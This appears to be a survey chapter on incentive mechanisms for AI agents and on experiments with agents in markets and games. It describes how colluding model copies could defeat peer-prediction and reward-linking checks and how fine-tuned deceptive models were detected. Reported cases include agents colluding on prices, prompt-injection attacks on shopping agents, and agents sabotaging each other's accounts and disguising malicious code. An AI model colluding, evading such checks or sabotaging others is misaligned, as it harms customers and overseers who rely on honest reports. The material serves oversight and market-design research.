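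The paper's two-state example can be read as a software check. Two agents inspect an update that is equally likely to be safe or flawed. If it is safe, neither finds a flaw. If it is flawed, exactly one does, with equal chances for each. H means that an agent has found nothing, and L means that it has found a flaw. Both agents prefer to approve the update whether or not it is flawed. The human gets 1 if both agents make the right decision and 0 otherwise, so the mechanism recommends approval only if both report H.

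An agent that has found nothing believes there is a 2/3 probability that the other has also found nothing. An agent that has found a flaw is certain that the other has found nothing. The scores are therefore as follows.

| Agent's own report | Other agent reports H | Other agent reports L |
|---|---|---|
| H (found nothing) | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| L (found a flaw) | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent that has found nothing expects $\tfrac23 \cdot \tfrac79 + \tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac19 = \tfrac59$ from saying so and $\tfrac13$ from inventing a flaw. An agent that has found a flaw gets 1 for reporting it and 7/9 for hiding it. Honesty is best in both cases, and the human always gets 1.

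Bergemann and colleagues don't consider collusion between the two agents, so the following calculation is not from their paper. Suppose both agents always report H. Each then scores 7/9 every time, compared with an average of 2/3 when both are honest. The mechanism recommends approving every update, including the flawed ones, and the human's payoff falls from 1 to 1/2. No other pair of reports gives the agents a higher total score. Raising $\Lambda$ doesn't help, because it also multiplies the gain from colluding.

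The agreement isn't stable by itself, because an agent that expects the other to report H can score 1 instead of 7/9 by reporting L, whether or not it has found a flaw. Two selfish agents would need some way to enforce the agreement, such as reading each other's code. Copies of one model that expect to make the same choice might not need enforcement.

Another bad outcome, in which one agent always reports L and the other always reports H, needs no enforcement because neither agent gains by switching. The agent reporting L would drop from 1 to 7/9, and the agent reporting H would drop from 1/9 to −1. The reports contain no information, the agents reject every update, and the human again gets 1/2. The agents' average score is 5/9, less than if both were honest, so they have no joint interest in this outcome. But an agent that cares only about its own score would like to be the one that always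 reports L.

### Peer prediction with language models

In practice, nobody can list the beliefs of every possible type of language model. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, get around this by having another model, called the expert, make the predictions. Several participants answer the same question. The expert estimates how likely participant $t$'s answer was, before and after seeing participant $s$'s answer, and $s$ receives the score

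$$\log \Pr(A_t \mid A_s) - \log \Pr(A_t).$$

For example, if seeing $s$'s answer raises the probability of $t$'s answer from 0.2 to 0.4, $s$ scores $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Nobody needs to know the correct answer. The idea is that someone who understands a problem can often guess others' mistakes, but someone who doesn't can't help predict the answers of those who do.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if everyone has the same beliefs about how answers are related, and that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score. Another equilibrium can tie with honesty, because the participants' answers would predict each other just as well if they all swapped "yes" and "no" and the expert knew it. A second theorem shows that honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when beliefs differ, provided there are enough participants and experts from the same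 population. Both theorems cover only one participant lying at a time.

The main experiment tested whether the scores could repair a model that had learned to deceive. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then collected answers from four copies of the model, one of them instructed to deceive, to questions from a set of 37,079 in 85 subjects. An expert model with only 135 million parameters scored the answers. The researchers then trained the deceptive model on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair.

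This restored most of the accuracy the model had lost. It worked better than asking a model to grade each answer directly, even when the grader had 7 billion parameters.

The scores were also better at detecting deception when the expert was much weaker than the participants. Models acting as judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, whereas peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the size of the expert. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert depends on the participants' answers, while one able to solve the problem alone hardly needs them. A misleading answer therefore makes a weak expert's predictions worse by a larger amount and earns a lower score.

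The results are uneven, however. The table shows how often an honest copy of a model scored higher than a deceptive copy of the same model, for some combinations of expert and participants. Guessing would give 50%.

| Expert | Participants | Honest copy scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM, 360 million parameters | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 80% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 77% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | Mistral, 7 billion | 53% |
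| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 44% |

Peer prediction also worked much better in some subjects than others. Across groups of questions, its scores correlated with accuracy at about 0.8 in mathematics, close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the scores for individual answers correlated negatively with correctness.

Further tests varied the number of deceivers among four participants. With the 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceiver scored lower than the honest participants, but two or three deceivers scored higher. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest participants still did better when two of the four were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. The calculation for the software check also suggests that deceivers can do better when there are more of them, because its score also rewards agreement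 on a lie.

These deceptive models didn't coordinate. Most were instructed to give false but convincing answers, although the method also worked against a model that had learned during ordinary training to mislead people. The deceptive models were small, with at most 27 billion parameters, and date from 2024 or earlier. A group of current models with access to the scoring rules and the ability to coordinate their answers would be a much harder test.

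### Rewards that link two agents

A designer can make each agent's reward depend on what another agent does, instead of asking agents for reports. Bergemann and colleagues consider two agents that both know the right amount to spend, $\theta$, but have biases $b_1$ and $b_2$. Each chooses an amount, $a_1$ or $a_2$, and the human wants both to choose $\theta$. The human doesn't know either bias but does know the function $f$ that relates them, $b_2 = f(b_1)$. This function must be continuous and strictly decreasing, with $f(0)=0$, so if one agent wants to spend too much, the other wants to spend too little.

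The designer gives both agents rewards that depend only on the difference between their choices. In equilibrium, this difference reveals both biases, and the rewards then cancel them. The agents end up choosing

$$a_1 = \theta - \tfrac{\eta}{2}(b_2-b_1), \qquad a_2 = \theta + \tfrac{\eta}{2}(b_2-b_1),$$

where the designer can make $\eta$ as small as it likes. The errors can therefore be as small as the designer likes, and there is only one equilibrium. If the biases are exactly opposite, the rewards reduce to a penalty for disagreement:

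$$-\tfrac12\Big(\tfrac1\eta - 1\Big)(a_2-a_1)^2 .$$

Suppose the biases are 0.2 and −0.2. Without the penalty, one agent spends 0.2 too much and the other 0.2 too little. With $\eta = 0.1$, the penalty brings their spending closer together, so each is off by 0.02.

What happens if the biases aren't opposite after all? This calculation, too, goes beyond the paper. Keeping the same penalty and solving for each agent's best choice gives errors of

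$$\frac{b_1+b_2}{2} \pm \frac{\eta}{2}(b_1-b_2),$$

with the plus sign for agent 1. As $\eta$ gets smaller, both errors tend to the average bias. With biases of 0.2 and 0.1, both agents end up spending about 0.15 too much, so the better agent gets worse.

Two copies of one model are likely to have the same bias. If both have a bias of 0.2, each spends 0.2 too much, just as it would without any rewards. They never disagree, so they never incur the penalty, however severe it is. This can happen without them communicating or intending to cooperate.

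No other reward based only on the difference between the agents' choices would solve this, because agents with a shared bias of 0.2 make the same choices as unbiased agents would if the right amount were 0.2 higher. To correct a shared bias, the designer needs independent evidence about the right amount, or an agent known to have a different bias. Bergemann and colleagues note that in practice biases may not lie on a known curve, and leave open how best to link rewards when they don't.

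### A weak supervisor with its own bias

Developers increasingly use a weaker model that they trust to supervise a stronger one that they don't. In Bergemann and colleagues' last example, the supervisor can tell how biased the stronger agent is, perhaps by reading its written reasoning, but doesn't know the right action and can't perform the task itself. The supervisor also has a bias, $w$. The human can give it one of three powers:

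- Approval: it either lets the agent act freely or imposes a fixed action of 1/2.
- Permissions: it decides which actions the agent may choose from.
- Rewards: it sets the agent's reward for each action.

A supervisor with more power can correct the agent more precisely, but towards the supervisor's own preferences. If it can set rewards, it offers $-2(b-w)a$ for action $a$, and the agent then chooses $\theta + w$, so the supervisor's bias $w$ replaces the agent's bias $b$.

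The table gives the human's average loss when the supervisor has a bias of 0.1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Agent's bias | Approval | Permissions | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.063 | 0.010 |

A supervisor with the power of approval lets the biased agent act freely. The human would have preferred the fixed action, which has a loss of 0.083, but the supervisor objects less to the agent's bias because it is biased in the same direction. A supervisor that controls permissions forbids any action below 0.2, even when the agent is unbiased.

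With these numbers, approval is best if the probability that the agent is biased is below about 9%, permissions are best between 9% and 12%, and rewards are best above that. If the supervisor's bias were 0.3, letting it set rewards would make the human lose 0.09 whatever the agent's bias was, which is more than the human would lose by always using the fixed action.

Another set of rules removes the supervisor's influence entirely. The human prepares a menu of reward schedules, one for each bias the agent might have, and the supervisor picks one by stating the agent's bias as $\hat b$. For an action $a$ between 0 and 1, the reward is $-2\hat b a$. The agent then acts as if its bias were $b - \hat b$, so it chooses exactly $\theta$ if the supervisor states the bias honestly.

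With only these rewards, a supervisor whose bias is 0.1 would understate the agent's bias by 0.1 and get its own favourite action. The menu therefore also allows two extreme actions, one far above 1 and one equally far below 0. The rewards for them are just high enough that the agent chooses one whenever it would otherwise want to go outside the range from 0 to 1. If the supervisor states the agent's bias honestly, this practically never happens. If the supervisor understates it by 0.1, the agent takes the high extreme action whenever the right action is above 0.9, which happens one time in ten. With extreme actions at 1.6 and −0.6, the lie raises the supervisor's average loss from 0.01 to 0.03, so the supervisor prefers to be honest.

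Bergemann and colleagues prove that this works for every supervisor whose bias is at most $\bar w$ in either direction, provided that the high extreme action is above

$$1 + \bar w + \sqrt{\bar w^2 + 2\bar w}$$

and the low one is equally far below 0. The human doesn't need to know the supervisor's bias but does need a bound on it. A larger bound requires more extreme actions. With $\bar w = 0.1$ the high action has to be above 1.56, and with $\bar w = 0.5$ it has to be above 2.62.

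To deter lies, the rules must let the agent take the extreme actions, which harm the human. An honest mistake has the same effect as a lie, so if the supervisor underestimates the agent's bias by 0.05, the agent takes an extreme action one time in twenty. A malicious supervisor, whose preferences have no known bound, could misstate the bias on purpose to cause these actions.

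## What AI agents have done in designed markets and games

Most of the mechanisms in the previous section exist only as proofs or small trials. Many more experiments have let AI agents set prices, trade or play short games under ordinary rules. What we can learn from them about hostile participants depends on whether any participant was adversarial, meaning that it aimed to deceive or harm others and not just to earn as much as possible. It also depends on whether the rules were enforced or only described to the agents, and on whether the researchers measured average results or the worst harm a participant could do.

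### High prices without an agreement

In the earlier pricing example, undercutting pays if the two suppliers meet only once. Suppose instead that they set prices repeatedly, and each responds to a price cut by charging the low price from then on. Undercutting earns a supplier 5 instead of 3 once, but 1 instead of 3 in every later round, so it doesn't pay if the suppliers expect at least one more round on average. High prices are then an equilibrium, even without an agreement between the suppliers.

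Emilio Calvano and three other economists showed in 2020 that simple programs can find such an equilibrium by trial and error. Each program kept a table of how profitable each price had been after each combination of recent prices, and at first often chose prices at random. The programs' profits typically ended up 70 to 90 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own, and both then gradually raised their prices again. But learning this took hundreds of thousands of rounds, which made the danger to real markets seem remote.

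Language models need less practice. In 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had copies of GPT-4 set prices in a similar game. The models settled on prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds, although nobody had told them to collude. Seemingly harmless changes to their instructions affected how high prices went, and the models' written plans often mentioned avoiding a price war.

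Newer models collude more openly when they can talk. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a game in which three to eight Claude agents sold a product with the same wholesale price, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When they could not communicate directly, they used a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny.

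Matching prices alone don't prove collusion, because sellers with identical costs would also charge the same price if they competed hard. The harm to customers depends on how far the shared price stays above the wholesale price. In theory, high prices are harder to sustain with more sellers. If $n$ sellers share the market equally and one that undercuts the others takes all of it for one round, the threat of a permanent price war deters undercutting only if the chance of another round is at least $1 - 1/n$. The threshold is two thirds for three sellers and seven eighths for eight, so a game that is likely enough to continue satisfies both.

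Copies of a model can make the same choices and still fail to cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player gains by defecting but all do better if nobody does, Anthropic's agents could communicate and settled on the same strategy. They then all defected together, which lowered their rewards. In another experiment, agents shared a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. With no way to coordinate, they flooded it with requests, and in one run it accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests.

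Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found that AI speculators colluded in a simulated financial market. These programs, which also learned by trial and error, earned more than competitive profits without communicating. In some conditions they did so by punishing aggressive trading. In others, all the programs stopped trying aggressive trades after a few unlucky losses, so they never learned that those trades would have been profitable.

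Dou and Goldstein's more recent research concerns investors who buy because prices have risen. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026), informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate these investors. For example, the speculators could buy at the same time to push up the price, wait for the investors to follow, and then sell to them.

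### Agents that trade for people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested a market with real goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee then got an agent with a $100 budget. For a week the agents posted offers and haggled in a chat channel without consulting the employees. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

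Anthropic also ran three copies of the market without exchanging the goods. In two of the four runs, each person had an equal chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or Haiku 4.5, its smallest. In these mixed runs, people with Opus made about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. Across all four runs, Anthropic estimates that an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. Opus sellers charged Haiku buyers $24.18 on average, about 30% more than they charged Opus buyers.

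People with the weaker model, Haiku, did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 was perfectly fair, they rated their deals at 4.06, and people with Opus rated theirs at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on prices after Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices of people who gave such instructions.

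Haggling rewards skill, so agents with better models get better prices. In a second-price auction, a weak agent can do as well for its owner as a stronger one would by bidding what the item is worth to the owner. Mechanisms in which honesty is a dominant strategy might therefore protect people who can't afford the best model.

Even a perfect mechanism would need agents that know what their owners want, and mechanism design usually assumes they do. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) tested this assumption in a market for second-hand books across six offices. After a conversation of about five minutes with its owner, each agent ranked ten books, and the owner ranked the same ten. The two rankings agreed on the order of 61% of all pairs of books, or about 27 of the 45 pairs, while random guessing would match on half. Anthropic found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short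 mainly because they knew too little about their owners. Even if an incentive-compatible mechanism made such agents report honestly, many of their reports would be wrong.

Anthropic then re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in Project Deal, the choice of model affected the results more than the instructions did.

Neither project involved an attacker. The participants were colleagues who volunteered, and Anthropic says it did not make the market in Project Deal especially competitive or adversarial. It expects that companies might try to manipulate agents' attention or trick them into revealing information.

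### When agents know each other's values

A seller's agent that knows the most a buyer will pay can use this to find a deal that suits both, or to charge that price. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested which effect is stronger. They gave ten recent models different amounts of information about the other participants and kept everything else the same. They told each agent to maximise its own gain, and in the main experiments every participant was a copy of the same model.

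The clearest losses came in a double auction with three buyers and three sellers. Each trader submits one price, and the software matches the highest bid with the lowest ask, the second-highest bid with the second-lowest ask, and so on. A pair trades at the midpoint of its two prices if the bid is at least as high as the ask. The table shows how much of the greatest possible gain the agents achieved over 30 such markets, for five of the ten models.

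| Model | Agents know only how traders rank | Agents know exact values and costs |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 97% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 99% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 92% |

For example, suppose a buyer values an item at 90 and the seller's cost is 20. A seller who knows the buyer's value might ask 70, while a buyer who knows the seller's cost might bid 40. They don't trade, and they lose a possible gain of 70. With full information, sellers in the experiment asked for prices further above their costs in every model, and buyers bid further below their values in all but one. The software still paired the right buyers and sellers. For Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, those pairs could have produced more than 99% of the possible gains if their prices had been compatible.

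These losses depend on the auction's rules, which give traders a reason to misstate their values. If honesty were a dominant strategy, learning the others' values would not change anyone's best bid. Preston McAfee designed a double auction with this property in 1992, but it sometimes cancels the least valuable trade. Testing the same models under McAfee's rules would show whether they bid honestly when misstating their values no longer helps them.

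In bargaining over a single item, knowing the exact values mostly helped whoever moved first. When GPT-5.1 agents knew the values and could exchange only one offer and one reply, sellers who made the offer took 97.3% of the gains, and sellers who replied got 0.4%. Game theory predicts this for selfish players, since the second player does better to accept a tiny share than to get nothing. When the agents knew only that a deal was possible, the shares were 68.8% and 27.4%. Longer conversations led to more equal deals for several models, but with six messages Grok 4.7 sellers still got 98.7% when they started and 17.4% when they didn't.

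The third setting was barter. In one example, two copies of Claude Sonnet 5 that each knew only their own values traded one unit for one, which produced half the possible total gain. When each also knew which good the other preferred, they traded two for two and produced all of it. When each knew the other's exact values, one agent got two units for one, which increased its own gain but reduced the total to 75% of the maximum.

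Across 90 such markets, giving agents exact values cut GPT-6 Sol's gains from 98% to 91% of the maximum but raised Sonnet 5's from 72% to 86%. When agents traded ten kinds of goods instead of two, exact values raised the total for nine of the ten models, presumably because good trades were harder to find. Full information gave nearly the best possible results when a mediator proposed the trades, even in markets where it made direct negotiation worse. This fits Myerson's picture of a mediator who hears both sides in confidence, but the experimenters supplied the true values, so the agents could not lie about them.

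Some agents in these markets misled each other, though none set out to do harm. One GPT-5.1 agent called a counteroffer "more balanced" although it raised the agent's own share from 26.7% to 93.3%. The other agent objected, and they reached a more equal deal. Erdogan and colleagues chose their markets to bring out particular conflicts, so the percentages don't predict what would happen in an ordinary market.

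### Hostile sellers, liars and saboteurs

Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market that Gagan Bansal and colleagues released in 2025, did include attackers. Customers' agents searched for restaurants and building contractors, talked to the businesses' agents, and paid for what they chose. In one set of tests, some businesses tried to manipulate the customers' agents with invented awards, false claims of popularity, warnings about rivals, or instructions hidden in their messages. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these attacks, but GPT-4o and two small open-weight models sent all their payments to the manipulators when faced with the strongest hidden instructions. All of these models are now old, and the tests covered only attacks the researchers wrote.

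The market also had a weakness that did not depend on dishonesty. Agents tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer. A marketplace could reduce this advantage by collecting offers until a deadline and showing them all together. Stock markets have faced a similar problem with fast traders. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) lists batch auctions, which process orders in groups, among the ways exchanges have redesigned their rules. Aldridge concludes that impossibility results still hold after such redesigns and that "only their cost moves."

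Anthropic tested whether agents can learn whom to distrust. An agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scouts that each saw part of the situation. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent. Because the reports overlapped, the agent could catch the liar by comparing them. As the scout lied more often, the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to 62%, while the stronger Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Like the peer-prediction experiments, this test relies on having enough honest sources to compare. It used only one scripted liar, so it doesn't show what would happen if three of the four scouts coordinated their lies.

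An agent can also be too sceptical. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and the facts that favoured the right one were known only to individual members. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17 to 36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Making agents more suspicious of unsupported claims would help against the lying scout, but it could lead a group to ignore the one member who knows the truth.

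Agents may turn hostile even if nobody designed them to be. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' work, and disguised malicious code as somebody else's. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled.

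This makes it hard to apply guarantees that hold against up to $t$ malicious participants. A designer who inspected these agents beforehand would have found no malicious ones, because the hostility came from their incompatible instructions. As in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, the harmful actions were also not among the options in any rulebook.

In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Zheng (2026) trained three kinds of trading program with different rewards: one to exploit price differences, one to manipulate the market, and one to follow the crowd. In a pilot using hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies, the manipulators caused the fewest but longest episodes of market stress, while the crowd-followers caused the most but shortest. A regulator who only counted episodes would therefore worry least about the manipulators. The results suggest using rules aimed at particular kinds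 of behaviour instead of uniform limits on volatility or trading volume.

### Rules that exist only in the prompt

Some researchers have added rules to a game to see whether agents behave better. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest such test, with 1,535 invented scenarios based on a public database of AI risks. In one, two defence ministers each choose whether to limit autonomous weapons or deploy them faster. Each scenario has the structure of one of six standard games, and both players are usually copies of the same model. The table shows how often 15 models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff.

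| Game | What makes it difficult | Best outcome reached |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Each side gains by defecting, whatever the other does | 47% |
| Battle of the sexes | Both want to agree, but on different options | 47% |
| Stag hunt | Cooperation is best but risky if the other side backs out | 57% |
| Chicken | Each side wants the other to give way, and refusing on both sides is disastrous | 77% |
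| Coordination | Both just need to choose the same option | 80% |
| No conflict | Nothing | 100% |

Overall, the models succeeded 61% of the time, ranging from 33% for Qwen3 30B to 87% for Claude Opus 4.5. Their cooperation depended heavily on the story. When Cobben and colleagues removed the story and gave only the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemmas, the models defected about 91% of the time. An opponent who can influence how an agent's situation is described may therefore influence how the agent plays.

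Cobben and colleagues then added five kinds of rule to the scenarios and tested six models:

- The players exchange messages before choosing, but the messages don't bind them.
- They sign a binding contract that fixes what one or both will do.
- They sign a contract with a penalty for breaking it.
- They pay each other depending on what they do.
- A trusted mediator privately recommends an action to each.

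Each rule came in four wordings: one conversational, one formal, one that stressed credibility, and one with a strong moral tone. On average, every rule led to the best outcome more often. The improvement ranged from 3 percentage points for contracts to 31 for the mediator. By model, it ranged from 4 points for GPT-5 Mini, which had little room to improve, to 31 for DeepSeek V3.2.

All of these rules existed only as extra text in the prompt. No mediator chose recommendations in response to what the players did, and a model that broke a contract lost nothing. The results therefore show how models respond to being told that an institution exists. A trustworthy-sounding recommendation to cooperate may work simply because models tend to follow advice, in which case it would be little use against an agent that wanted to exploit the other side.

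The game of chicken shows why enforcement matters. Two drivers head towards each other. Each does best by driving straight on if the other swerves, but if both drive on, they crash. After reading that the other side had promised or contracted to swerve, models often drove straight on. Crashes rose from 6% of games to 26% with messages and 38% with contracts. An enforced contract that bound both drivers to swerve would have made a crash impossible. Contracts still improved the average over all six games, so the crashes are easy to overlook.

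Games between different models, none of which was trying to do harm, give the only indication of how cooperative models would fare against less cooperative ones. The best outcome was 6 percentage points less common in these games, and the loss fell mainly on the most cooperative models.

### Sanctions compared with a ban

Pierucci and colleagues tested their proposed institutions in a companion paper, *Governing LLM Collusion in Multi-Agent Cournot Markets* (2026). In a Cournot market, sellers choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose two sellers have no costs and the price is 100 minus their total output. If they compete, each produces 33.3 and earns about 1,111. If they collude, each produces 25 and earns 1,250, and customers pay 50 per unit instead of 33.3. To deter collusion, the expected sanction must exceed the roughly 139 that each seller gains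 from it.

The study compared three arrangements across six combinations of models, with 90 runs per arrangement. In the first, nothing restrained the agents. In the second, their prompt contained a written ban on collusion. In the third, software checked for evidence of collusion and applied sanctions from a public rulebook. Severe collusion occurred in half of the unrestrained runs and in 5.6% of those with sanctions. The ban alone produced no reliable improvement.

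This experiment is better evidence for institutions than the prompts in GT-HARMBENCH, because the sanctions had consequences within the game. It supports Pierucci and colleagues' claim that agents respond to incentives when a plain prohibition fails. But the sanctions worked on agents whose task was to make money, and the experiment included none whose goal was to do harm.

### Average results and worst cases

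The table compares the main experiments.

| Experiment | Was anyone adversarial? | Were the rules enforced? | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano's pricing programs | No, selfish | Yes, by the simulation | Average profits and prices |
| Fish's language-model sellers | No, selfish | Yes, by the simulation | Average profits and prices |
| Dou and Goldstein's first speculators | No, selfish | Yes, by the simulation | Average profits and market efficiency |
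| Anthropic's pricing game | No, selfish | Yes, by the simulation | Whether agents colluded |
| Anthropic's Project Deal | No | Yes, owners exchanged the goods in the real run | Average prices, deals and satisfaction |
| Anthropic's Project Swap | No | Yes, by the trading floor | Average fit with owners' tastes |
| Magentic Marketplace | Yes, in the manipulation tests | Yes, by the simulation | Average welfare, and payments lost to listed attacks |
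| Erdogan and colleagues | No, selfish | Yes, by the software | Average gains and how agents shared them |
| Zheng | Yes, one type of trader | Yes, by the simulation | Frequency and length of market stress |
| Cobben and colleagues | No | No, the added rules were only text | Average rate of the best outcome |
| Cournot market | No, selfish | Yes, when there were sanctions | Average level and frequency of collusion |

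None of these experiments establishes a limit on harm. The manipulation tests in Magentic Marketplace come closest because they measured what customers lost to an attack, but a real attacker could try thousands of messages and keep the one that worked best. Repeating a test under the same conditions doesn't solve this problem. Even if 90 runs produced no severe collusion, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and that estimate applies only to agents and conditions like those in the test. An attacker looks for different conditions, so a worst-case test has to include someone who searches for them and is rewarded for finding harmful ones.
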